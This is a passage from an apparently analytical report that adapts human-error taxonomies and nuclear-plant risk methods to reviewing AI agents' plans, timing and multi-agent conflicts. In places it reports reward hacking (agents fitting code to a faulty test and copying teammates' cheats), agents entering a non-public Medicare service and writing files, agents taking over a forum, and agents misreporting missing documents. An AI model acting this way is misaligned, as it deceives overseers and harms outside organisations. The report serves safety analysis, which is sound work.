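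| Jump backward | Performing an earlier action again | After writes resume, agent copies from the old database again and overwrites new orders |
| Repetition | Repeating the last action | Agent runs the copy twice in a row and duplicates records |
| Intrusion | Performing an action that belongs to no step | Agent deletes large files to free disk space |

Software could find most of these phenotypes in a log of tool calls if someone has written down the order of the steps and any time limits. Timing errors can be hazards in their own right, and intrusions are especially hard to predict because they could be almost anything. The list has no phenotype for the right action on the wrong object. Bolton thinks this could be a serious gap, although if an agent deletes the wrong database, an observer could record an omission and an intrusion.

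"First-order" phenotypes are combinations of these. In a reversal, someone skips a step, does the next one and then jumps back, as when the operator opens the steam valve before the feed valve. In a capture, several intrusions in a row form part of another sequence. For example, an agent that should archive a customer's records might start the usual steps for closing an account.

Hollnagel's first-order list also includes "recovery", which means going back to do missed steps. If an agent notices that it skipped the backup test and goes back to run it, the software would flag this as a departure from the sequence, even though going back was the right thing to do.

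### Causes in the mind

Reason classifies errors by their causes. Within slips, his 1990 scheme distinguishes failures of attention, which Bolton summarises:

- Something familiar captures a person's attention, and they do that instead.
- An interruption makes them miss a step.
- They lose track of what they meant to do.
- They confuse two similar objects.
- They blend two tasks together.

Paying too much attention can also cause errors. Someone who stops mid-routine to check their progress may misjudge where they are and then omit, repeat or reverse steps.

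The same cause can produce different forms of error. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason explains that people returning from an interruption may overestimate how much they had done and skip a step, or underestimate it and repeat one.

### One omission, several remedies

The same form of error can also have different causes. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, describe an automated controller that gives fluids to patients during heart surgery. Setting it up takes 11 steps. Physicians frequently left out the ninth, which is to close a small wheel on a clip. Nothing about the device suggests that this step is necessary.

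| Problem | Contributing conditions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Physician doesn't know about the step | It appears on one page of a 40-page manual, and physicians get little training on each device | Better manual or training |
| Physician knows but forgets | Nothing prompts the step, and distractions are common | A reminder, such as a checklist |
| Physician doesn't notice the omission | The device gives no visible sign that the assembly is wrong | Feedback on the state of the device |

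More training would do little for a physician who knows the step but forgets it under pressure. Woods and colleagues report that physicians could still easily forget the step even after the omission had contributed to a device failure. They also suggest a "forcing function", a design that stops the user from continuing until they perform the step. This would work whether the physician didn't know the step or was distracted, so a designer could choose it without knowing the cause.

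### Joining form and cause

Bolton tried to connect the two approaches using the formal task models described earlier, in which each activity has conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. Anyone who departs from the task must have broken at least one of these conditions. The broken condition shows where they departed and what information they failed to attend to.

Suppose somebody is collecting a finished cup of coffee and starts adding water because the tank is low. Bolton calls this a capture intrusion, because the precondition for adding water is true but it is the wrong point in the task. If they try to collect the coffee while the machine is still brewing, they make a premature intrusion, because they have reached the right point in the task but ignored the precondition. (Bolton uses "intrusion" more broadly than Hollnagel, to include actions that belong to the task but come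 at the wrong time.) If they take the coffee and leave the machine on, they make a post-completion omission, which means they achieve the main goal but forget the remaining steps. An agent could do the same by switching the application to the new database and reporting success without resuming writes.

Bolton classifies each of Hollnagel's phenotypes and Reason's slips under the taxonomy. This shows that the taxonomy is broad, but not that analysts would classify real errors correctly. The taxonomy has 41 types of error for activities and another 11 for single actions, which is probably too many for people to work through in a meeting, though software could handle them.

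The causes it identifies are also not very specific. "Did not attend to the precondition" could mean that the person was distracted or that they misread a display. Bolton deliberately leaves out mistakes, where someone doesn't know how to do the task, so a physician who had never heard of the ninth step would fall outside the taxonomy. (A later section considers mistakes in the plan itself.) For agents, this lack of detail is partly an advantage, because a reviewer can establish that an agent switched databases when the row counts differed without assuming anything about its psychology.

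### Which causes carry over to agents?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, and explicitly does not assume that agents think like people. With that caution, some of Reason's causes have reasonable counterparts:

| Cause in people | Possible counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Forgetting an intention | An early instruction is no longer in the text the model is working from, or is still there but has no effect |
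| Confusing similar objects | Agent picks a test server whose name resembles the live one |
| Habit | Agent assumes that a database has the usual layout instead of looking |
| Interruption | Connection drops, and the agent can't tell whether its last action went through |
| Fatigue | None obvious |

There is some evidence for these. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of agents at work and found four recurring patterns. Agents guessed how data was organised without inspecting it, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, and reasoned wrongly because of irrelevant data. When tasks were demanding, they also produced malformed tool calls and got stuck in loops, which is perhaps the closest parallel to a person under stress. The guessing resembles habit, since Reason notes that people doing familiar tasks may accept a rough match to what they expect,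 but it is much less clear whether the mechanism is similar.

The match also matters less than the remedy. Repeating an instruction just before the relevant step should help if it has dropped out of the agent's text, but may do nothing if the agent still has the instruction and ignores it.

### Pursuing a score instead of the task

Lists of slips are written for people who are trying to do the task. Reason puts departures from rules in a separate category, violations, which also needs some adjustment for agents. Training rewards a model for high scores, and the model can learn to get a high score without doing the work it is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

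In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but it could pass only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

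Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Among agents with an empty record, and so no cheat to copy, 44% cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 6% when that sentence was missing. The second is that agents can copy a method from the record, since it contains code that passes. This is supported by the 34% of agents that cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Both explanations are probably partly right. A company could correct the acceptance label to address the first problem, but would have to remove the code to address the second. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

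Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

A reviewer who checked only the order and timing of steps would miss this failure, because the agent wrote code, ran the tests and submitted the result as the procedure required. The guide word "other than" might prompt a reviewer to ask whether the agent could write the wrong kind of code, but not what it had seen its teammates do.

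### Taxonomies of agent failure

Researchers have also built taxonomies from agents' own failures instead of adapting taxonomies of human error. The best known is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They read 150 records of agents working in teams and derived 14 failure modes from them, in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of results.

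MAST mixes the forms of errors with their causes. "Step repetition" and "premature termination" are close to Hollnagel's phenotypes, while "loss of conversation history" is a cause that might lead to a repeated step. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour that looks similar can have different root causes.

Annotators agreed well on the labels. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Three annotators reached 0.88 on 15 records, and agreement was 0.79 on systems not used to build the taxonomy. A language model's agreement with the human experts was 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) later applied MAST to other failed runs and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label, not corrected for chance. High agreement suggests that the definitions are clear, but it does not establish that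 the labels identify what caused a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models given identical inputs and definitions could still disagree about detailed causes.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), Shah, Morovati and colleagues analysed 385 faults from 40 software projects. They listed fault types, symptoms and root causes separately, then looked for pairs that often occurred together. For instance, failed login requests were strongly associated with code that mishandled expired credentials. Such associations could help a reviewer trace a symptom to its likely cause. But the data came from bug reports and repairs, so the taxonomy covers faults in the software around the model better than bad choices by the agent. Shah and colleagues also resolved disagreements over the fault labels through discussion and give no kappa for them.

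Some causes can't be identified from an agent's messages. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Agents sometimes reported that nobody had provided a document when they had never asked the agent that had it. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't distinguish this from deliberate deception without the logs.

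### Does "human error" explain anything?

Human-error taxonomies have been controversial for decades. Read and colleagues trace much of the dispute to a 1983 conference, where David Woods called for researchers to examine how design produces human error. Hollnagel went further and questioned whether human error exists as a distinct phenomenon. Sidney Dekker later contrasted an "old view", in which error causes accidents, with a "new view", in which error results from problems in the wider system.

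Woods and colleagues argue that calling an action an error is a social judgement, which people usually make after an accident, when they know the outcome. The same action might have attracted no attention on another day. Once investigators call an action an error, they may also stop looking for what made it likely.

Reason argues that errors take recurrent and predictable forms, which makes it possible to prepare for them. Critics such as Woods and colleagues do not really deny this. They call the omitted ninth step erroneous by the standard of the written procedure, and say that researchers can predict the forms errors will take, but not when or how often they will occur. Their book opens with a parable in which managers ask how anyone knows that redesigning the system will be worth the cost, and the reformers struggle to answer.

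The critics seem right that "error" is a poor explanation, but it can still be a useful description. Hollnagel's phenotypes are consistent with his doubts, because recording that somebody skipped a step does not imply that they were to blame. In an example from Reason, a small number of signals on British railways accounted for a large share of the cases in which trains passed a red light. The form of the error was predictable, but the best explanation was that those signals were badly placed or hard to see.

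A reviewer can therefore do a fair amount of the work on an agent's plan by considering only the forms that errors could take. Knowing that the agent might skip the backup test is enough to work out the consequences and to recommend that the server refuse to delete a database until the test has passed. But the reviewer needs to know the cause to estimate how likely the omission is, or to choose between rewriting the instructions and changing how the company scores the agent.

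The cause can also determine whether a safeguard works. An agent that has lost an instruction will stop when the server refuses the deletion. An agent pursuing a score might write a false test result, so the server would have to run the test itself or get the result from a program that the agent can't alter.

Asking the agent why it skipped the test may not explain the error because, as Vaid notes, a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. But investigators can run the same agent many times from the same starting point, which they can rarely do with people. They can then change one condition, such as the label on a teammate's work, and see whether the agent skips the test less often.

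## Extra and substituted actions, which no list can exhaust

A reviewer can find every step an agent might skip by reading the plan. The database plan has eight steps, so there are eight ways to skip one. The plan helps much less with extra actions (Hollnagel's intrusions) and with substitutions, in which the agent does something else instead of a step.

Suppose the agent can make 200 different tool calls. It could insert an extra call before the first step, after the last, or in any of the seven gaps between steps, which gives 9 × 200 = 1,800 possible insertions. It could also replace any of the eight steps with one of the other 199 calls, which gives 8 × 199 = 1,592 substitutions. With two errors, the gap is far wider:

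| Type of error | One error | Two errors of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8 | 28 |
| Insertion | 1,800 | 1,800,000 |
| Substitution | 1,592 | 1,108,828 |

These figures leave out the arguments. If a server holds 10,000 files, a single call that deletes a file becomes 10,000 different actions.

Guide words don't solve this. Applying "skip" to the backup test produces one deviation, and the reviewer only has to work out its consequences. "As well as" and "other than" prompt the reviewer to consider an extra or different action, but don't identify which one. In a chemical plant, a team can narrow the possibilities by looking at what is within reach, such as the valve next to the correct one. Physical proximity doesn't limit an agent in this way, because a call to the billing system may be as easy to make as a call to the database.

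### The same problem in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have struggled with this for decades. They use probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) to estimate how likely different combinations of failures are to cause a serious accident. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) explains that most PSAs assume operators either respond correctly to an accident or don't respond at all. They generally leave out actions that make the accident worse, partly because the set of possible actions is "virtually unlimited".

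In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The valve's indicator was misleading, and the operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. Much of the core melted. An analyst who asked only whether operators might fail to start the emergency cooling would have missed the possibility that they would cut it back.

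In 2017, He and colleagues surveyed nuclear plants and technical organisations about errors that operators make while responding to an accident. Of the 17 that answered the question about harmful extra actions, only four explicitly modelled these actions and their effects. Six did not consider them, and the other seven allowed for them when estimating error probabilities, but perhaps not when working out the consequences.

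### Searching backwards from the harm

One solution is to start with a harmful outcome and look for actions that could cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a method of this kind called ATHEANA, which it describes in *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000). Analysts choose a type of accident and identify the functions the plant needs to survive it, such as cooling the core. They then list the ways each function could fail and the operator actions that would produce each failure. For example, if a pump has to keep running, an operator might stop it or prevent it from starting automatically. This list is fairly short because a plant has a limited number of safety functions, and analysts don't have to consider the thousands of actions that affect none of them.

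The analysts also have to work out why a trained operator would do such a thing. In ATHEANA, the explanation is an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes the wrong action likely. The NRC considers it straightforward to define the unsafe actions but very difficult to link them to particular contexts, so with a backward search, much of the difficulty shifts from identifying actions to identifying the circumstances that lead to them.

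In *A Description of the Revised ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis)*, Forester, Bley and colleagues explain how analysts search for these circumstances. The method borrows the idea of guide words from HAZOP but applies them to the accident instead of the operator's steps. Analysts ask, for instance, what would happen if a leak were larger or smaller than operators expect, or developed faster or slower. They also examine the decision points in the procedures and look for equipment faults that could produce confusing symptoms. An earlier version had too many places where "a miracle has to occur" because it gave so little guidance, and the revision was partly meant to fix this.

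The context can greatly change the estimated risk. *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) compares estimates of the probability that operators would wrongly stop emergency water injection after a leak. A Swiss study that assumed fairly ordinary conditions estimated 0.000064. An ATHEANA example estimated 0.1 for a leak from a stuck safety valve, which the analysts assumed was certain to mislead operators. The second estimate is more than 1,500 times the first, partly because only the Swiss analysts allowed for operators correcting the error. Both estimates rely heavily on judgement, so they are poor evidence of actual error rates.

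A reviewer could search backwards from "the company permanently loses customer records" in the database plan. If 12 of the 200 calls can delete or overwrite data, there are 9 × 12 = 108 insertions to consider instead of 1,800. The reviewer can then ask what might prompt each one, such as a full disk. The reviewer still has to think of the harmful outcomes, but there are far fewer of these than possible actions, and a company can reuse the list for other plans. (STPA, which a later section covers, also starts from harmful outcomes.)

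A reviewer who looks only for destructive calls can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Suppose the agent renames the backup file, and a nightly program deletes any file whose name it doesn't recognise. The reviewer would leave out the rename, because renaming a file doesn't destroy anything by itself.

### Right actions at the wrong time

The Commission Errors Search and Assessment method (CESA), from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, narrows the search differently. *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study* (Reer, Dang and Hirschberg, 2004) describes how analysts first list the key actions that operators have to take in response to various events, then look for situations where each action would be inappropriate. The assumption is that operators are most likely to take a harmful action if they already know it and would be right to take it in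 other circumstances.

One error the Swiss researchers studied was starting a reactor coolant pump when its cooling was impaired, which could cause coolant to leak through the pump's seals. They estimated the probability of this error at 0.012, nearly 200 times their estimate for wrongly stopping the emergency injection. According to Reer, the probability was high mainly because the emergency procedure could mislead operators and because they also had to prevent a steam bubble from forming. The operators would therefore have a sensible reason to start the pump.

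For the database plan, a reviewer could consider each of the nine places where the agent might insert any of the plan's eight calls, which gives only 72 combinations. These include some of the worst errors, such as deleting the old database before the new one works. But they don't include deleting the backup to free disk space, because no step in the plan deletes the backup. Reer and colleagues acknowledge that CESA covers only some types of error. Reer later warned about familiar actions that appear in no procedure, and clearing space on a full disk is a good example.

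The British nuclear operator EDF Energy has proposed looking for complex errors of this kind only at points where operators must make a decision. A trial of this approach was reportedly practical and needed few resources. It would save less work for an agent that decides what to do after every tool call, since nearly every step would be a decision point.

### Generating errors by computer

A computer can consider many more combinations than a team can. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, start from a formal model of a task, written in the EOFM notation described earlier. Their software replaces every action in the model with a small structure that allows several possibilities:

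- the person performs the correct action
- the person omits it
- the person repeats it
- the person performs any other available action, before, after or instead of the correct one

The analyst sets a maximum number of errors, and the software counts them. Combining these possibilities produces some of the phenotypes on Hollnagel's list (omissions, jumps, repetitions and intrusions) but not timing errors such as starting too late.

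The analyst also needs a formal model of the machine and a precise statement of what must never happen. A program called a model checker then explores every state that the person and machine can reach together, and prints the sequence of events that led to any violation it finds. If it finds none, this proves that the model is safe for up to that number of errors.

Bolton and colleagues tried this on a simplified radiation therapy machine, loosely modelled on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine can treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much beam current and needs a device called a spreader to reduce the intensity. The machine must not fire at the X-ray power level unless the spreader is in place.

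When the operator made no errors, the model checker found no violation. When it allowed one error, it found this sequence:

1. The operator means to choose electrons but presses "X" instead of "E". The spreader moves into place, and the beam goes to the X-ray power level.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment data on the screen and goes back.
3. The operator presses "E". The spreader moves out immediately, but the beam takes longer to change power.
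4. The operator confirms the correct data, waits until the screen indicates that the beam is ready, and fires.
5. The beam is still at the X-ray power level, so the patient may receive a lethal dose.

A HAZOP team could easily miss this. By applying "other than" to the choice of treatment, the team would identify pressing the wrong key as a possible error, but might then list the data on the screen as a safeguard because it lets the operator notice and correct the mistake. In this sequence the safeguard works, but the operator's correction creates the hazard.

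The fix prevented the machine from indicating that the beam was ready until it reached the correct power level. The model checker then found no violation with up to four errors.

The difficulty is the amount of computation:

| Model | Errors allowed | Result | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0 | Safe | 1,648 | 0.9 seconds |
| Original design | 1 | Unsafe | – | 44 seconds |
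| Corrected design | 1 | Safe | 114,708 | 47 seconds |

Allowing one error increased the number of states about 70-fold, although the operator had only five keys to choose from. In separate tests on very small tasks, Bolton and colleagues found that the number of states and the running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed, and faster when more actions were available. A task with two correct actions, 16 available actions and up to eight errors exhausted the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. A modern computer with more memory could handle only a few more errors, because the growth is exponential.

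Methods that generate errors from their psychological causes need much less computation. But Bolton, Molinaro and Houser note in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (2019) that the phenotype method tends to be better at testing a system against extraneous actions. In studies of a radiation machine and a pain-medication pump, each approach found failures that the other could not reproduce. The 2019 paper introduces a method that covers both.

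For an agent with 200 calls, it would probably make sense to combine automatic generation with a backward search, and give the model checker only the dozen calls that can destroy data. Somebody would still have to model the databases and the programs that use them. The 2012 method also has a weakness that matters more for agents. If an error leads to a situation the task model doesn't cover, the model checker stops exploring that sequence, whereas a person or an agent might improvise.

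### Forbidding calls or permitting them

Analysts can also drop the task model and let the operator do anything the machine accepts, in any order. Bolton and colleagues point out that this analysis is sometimes useless, because in many systems the operator can always cause a disaster. A pilot, for example, can always crash the plane. Similarly, if an agent has unconditional permission to delete the live database, no analysis of its plan can show that it won't. The obvious remedy is to change the permission.

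This remedy is easier to apply to agents than to people. At Illiopolis, the operator used an air hose to bypass the interlock, and no list of the plant's controls would have included every tool someone might pick up. An agent can act only through the tools and permissions it has, so a company can usually list them.

The company can then forbid the calls it considers harmful or permit only those the task needs. The main difference is what happens when the reviewer overlooks a call. The agent can still make a harmful call that is missing from the forbidden list, but if a useful call is missing from the permitted list, the agent gets stuck until somebody adds it. Getting stuck is annoying, but it is much less likely to cause serious harm, and the company finds out about the omission.

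Suppose the database plan needs only ten of the 200 calls. Permitting only those ten reduces the possible insertions from 1,800 to 90 and the substitutions from 1,592 to 72. A reviewer could look through all 162 in an afternoon.

A permitted list has three important limitations:

- **Dangerous calls that the task needs.** The list has to include deleting the old database, so the company should withhold that permission until the new database has run for a week.
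- **Arguments.** An agent with permission to copy data can still copy it in the wrong direction unless the company also fixes the source and destination.
- **General-purpose tools.** If one permitted tool runs any program that the agent writes, that single entry may allow thousands of different actions.

The approach also works better for some tasks than others. A company can specify the calls for moving a database fairly precisely, but an agent doing research on the web may need pages that nobody could name in advance. In guidance from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, recommends several overlapping layers of protection, including isolating agents, strictly controlling how they interact with other systems, and continuously monitoring the tools they use (ASD, 2026).

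### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the agent reached parts of a Medicare statistics service that the government says were not public. The service also offers statistics that anyone can download anonymously, so the agent had a legitimate reason to visit it.

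OpenAI and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disagreed about what else happened. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

"As well as" fits this error because the agent obtained non-public information in addition to public statistics. Applying "other than" to the source of the data, as in the IEC worksheet, would also have identified it. But a reviewer could have used either guide word only if the plan had included a step such as "download statistics from the Medicare portal". If the agent chose its sources as it went, the only step to review might have been "find out what public healthcare costs".

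A backward search would have been more useful, because a reviewer could have started from the outcome "the agent enters part of another organisation's system without permission" without knowing that the Medicare portal existed. A list of permitted websites would probably not have helped, because a reasonable list would have included the portal. The company would have had to limit what the agent could do there, for example by letting it download published reports but not explore the server or write to it.

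*OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes a second case, in which Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum and that OpenAI had not disclosed this. The guide word "as well as" covers this case only because it covers any extra action. A team applying it to an ordinary task would be unlikely to think of the agents taking over a forum.

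Companies can also be slow to notice extraneous actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it did not discover or disclose those two until months later. A check at the end of a step usually establishes only that the agent did what it was supposed to do, so an agent can pass it despite having taken extra actions. To find those actions, the company has to compare the log of tool calls with what the task permitted.

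## Errors of timing, order and overlap

The extra actions in the previous section were outside the agent's task. An agent can also do harm by taking actions within its task at the wrong time, even if it carries out each one correctly.

### Four meanings of "wrong time"

"Wrong time" can refer to an action's place in the sequence, its clock time, its duration, or what somebody else is doing at that moment. The examples below come from the database plan.

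| What is wrong | Guide words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the sequence | Before, after, out of sequence | Agent resumes writes before it switches the application |
| Clock time | Early, late | Agent stops writes at noon, when most customers order, instead of at 3 a.m. |
| Duration | Too long, too short | Agent leaves writes off for six hours |
| Relation to another activity | Interference effects from others | Agent copies the last changes while an engineer is restructuring the tables |

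An agent that stops writes at the wrong time, such as noon, may still do every step in order and take no longer than usual, so the guidewords "out of sequence" and "too long" would not lead a reviewer to the error.

As mentioned earlier, PII's guide words cover order well and duration partly, but not clock time. None of them asks about anyone else's work either. The basic set that Rausand gives for procedures has no timing words at all, though "early" and "late" appear among the extras. Borrelli (2015), in *Risk Assessment*, puts "too long" and "too late" in the same cell of a HAZOP table, but an operator who opens a valve an hour late, for exactly the right ten minutes, has made only one of these errors. (STPA, which a later section covers, also separates timing from duration.)

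The only prompt for overlap in these lists is "interference effects from others", which Rausand adapts from Kirwan. It refers to other staff doing tasks at the same time, usually in the same place. For agents, "the same place" would have to mean the same data.

Clock time can matter even when an agent works alone, because something may expire while it plans. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents. On two of the nine test pages they built, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA expired if the agent took too long to plan its next action. No agent design they tested prevented these failures. Retrying may fail for the same reason.

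### Two procedures that are safe separately

A team reviewing one procedure mostly assumes that nothing changes except what the steps change. If two agents work at once, their steps can mix in many different orders. Suppose one agent has *m* steps, the other has *n*, and each keeps to its own sequence. Choosing which of the *m* + *n* places the first agent's steps occupy settles the whole order, so the number of possible orders is:

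(*m* + *n*)! ÷ (*m*! × *n*!)

Two sequences of 5 steps each can interleave in 10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252 ways, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Two sequences of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a team that spent one minute on each would need 128 days without a break. Three agents with 5 steps each can produce 756,756 orders. These figures treat each step as instantaneous. The parallel operators in Bolton's task models let steps overlap, which adds cases such as a deletion halfway through a copy.

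Dependencies between steps rule out some orders. If the first agent's third step has to come before the second agent's third step, only half of the 252 orders remain. More importantly, most orders lead to the same result, because most steps don't affect each other. If only two of the first agent's ten steps involve the backup, and only one of the second agent's ten does, the 184,756 orders reduce to three cases that could affect the backup differently: the second agent's step comes before, between or after the first agent's two.

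To use this shortcut, a reviewer has to know what each agent reads as well as what it changes. The reads can be hard to identify. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that tries to reconstruct them automatically, but it could observe only 26% of them in one set of tasks.

### The backup that disappears

Suppose a second agent runs a nightly clean-up job that frees storage by deleting any backup without a "keep" label. The first agent makes and tests its backup on Monday evening but waits until Tuesday morning to stop writes, by which time the clean-up job has deleted the backup.

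Both agents followed their instructions. A team could apply "skip", "part of" and "other than" to all eight steps of the database plan without finding this problem, because the agent does each step as intended. A team reviewing the clean-up job would find that it deletes unlabelled backups, as it is meant to do.

The precondition for step 3, that the backup has passed its test, doesn't help either. It is still true on Tuesday because it describes something that happened on Monday. "A tested backup exists" would be a better precondition, since the agent could discover that it is false.

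Only four of the first agent's steps create, check or rely on the backup, so there are 5! ÷ (4! × 1!) = 5 places where the clean-up could fall:

| When the clean-up runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 (back up) | No effect, because the backup doesn't exist yet |
| Between steps 1 and 2 (test the backup) | The test fails, and the agent makes a new backup |
| Between steps 2 and 8.2 (check the backup again) | The agent moves the data with no backup, but stops at 8.2 |
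| Between steps 8.2 and 8.3 (delete the old database) | The agent deletes the old database with no backup |
| After step 8.3 | The old database and the backup are both gone |

Because the job runs every night and at least a week separates steps 2 and 8, the outcome in the third row is almost certain, and the company goes about a week without a backup. It could be worse if the job instead deleted backups once they were a week old, because the deletion would be close to step 8 and could happen between the check and the moment when the agent relies on it.

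The error in the last row leaves the company in the same position as the one in the fourth, and no check in the plan can prevent it because it happens after the plan has ended. Somebody has to decide how long the backup must be kept after the move and set the clean-up job not to delete it sooner.

### Conditions that change after the check

Programmers use the term "time of check to time of use" for a pattern in which one step checks that a condition is true, the condition changes, and a later step relies on it anyway. Researchers often study the pattern as a security problem, but the change need not come from an attacker.

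Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 realistic tasks for agents, such as managing email and bank accounts, and judged that 56 contained a check whose result could go out of date before the agent acted on it. This count does not measure how often the error happens. There is still little research on the problem, and a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), places only two papers in this category.

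Agents are more exposed to timing errors than ordinary programs because they reason between actions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a tool call may take milliseconds while the model's reasoning takes seconds or minutes, during which other agents can change the same data several times. They also describe a related error, the "lost update", in which two agents read the same file, change different parts and save their own versions, so the second save erases the first agent's work.

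### Evidence from agents working at once

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a clash between two agents on a live computer cluster. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty version of its software and restore the correct version. Agent B had to copy one of those services for a trial release. A listed the affected services before the copy existed. B read the service's version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty software. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version.

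Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done no better, because each action was correct when the agent took it. This seems slightly too strong, because A's final check listed the new copy. A decided the copy was outside the task, but a more careful agent might have looked at it.

Lyu and colleagues built ten such conflicts and ran each ten times. Without coordination, the agents got the right result in 13% of runs. The tasks were designed to clash, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary work.

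In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of programming tasks that two developers might give to separate agents. Some pairs required incompatible edits to the same code, though a combined solution existed. Others required the two agents to agree on how their code would connect. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, on 50 pairs of the first kind and 35 of the second.

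| Arrangement | Incompatible edits | Connecting code |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| One agent finishes, then the other starts | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |

Agents working in turn used about as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as agents working at the same time, so most of the loss on incompatible edits seems to come from the overlap rather than from splitting the work. Messages helped little, partly because of their timing. About a third went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar pattern with older models on 652 tasks. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent doing both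 tasks, and messages often came too late to affect decisions.

Agents can also act too early. In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a team of 2 to 100 held part of the data for a problem. In 37% of the analysed runs, agents submitted answers before hearing from enough of the others. One agent answered 208 after contacting 28 out of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114.

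It is much less clear how common these failures are outside experiments. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tested agents on 417 pairs of related changes to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Only one of 834 runs produced code that worked separately but failed when combined. When they deliberately made one change break something the other relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed. The first result may understate how common these failures are, because developers had already reviewed those changes and had probably removed most conflicts. The second result shows what happens when a conflict exists but doesn't measure how often conflicts occur.

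User reports at least confirm that the problem occurs in practice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts 36 reports of agents working from inconsistent versions of shared information, including one in which updates from parallel agents went missing. Current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data, as *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes, so taxonomies built from agents' failures may understate the problem.

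### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to let one agent finish before the next starts, but this is slow and becomes impractical with hundreds of agents. A company can instead decide in advance which agent may change what, and whose work comes first. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested this on a task where one agent changed a data format that another used. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs with the schedule, and in none of 15 with only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. Muku built the scheduler, which also told the second agent exactly how the format would change, so the order of work may explain only part of the improvement.

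**Checking again at the moment of action** shortens the gap in which a condition can change. Lilienthal and Hong combined the check and the action in one tool call, which cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. But this and two other remedies together reduced the share of runs containing the error only from 12% to 8%. Their automatic detector found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences, so the main difficulty may be knowing which checks to combine with actions. Jiang and colleagues reduced the gap to about a tenth of a second for browser agents, but couldn't remove it, because an agent can't freeze a web page. In the database plan, the server could check for the backup and delete the old database in a single operation. This closes the gap only if the server can also stop anyone from deleting the backup during that operation.

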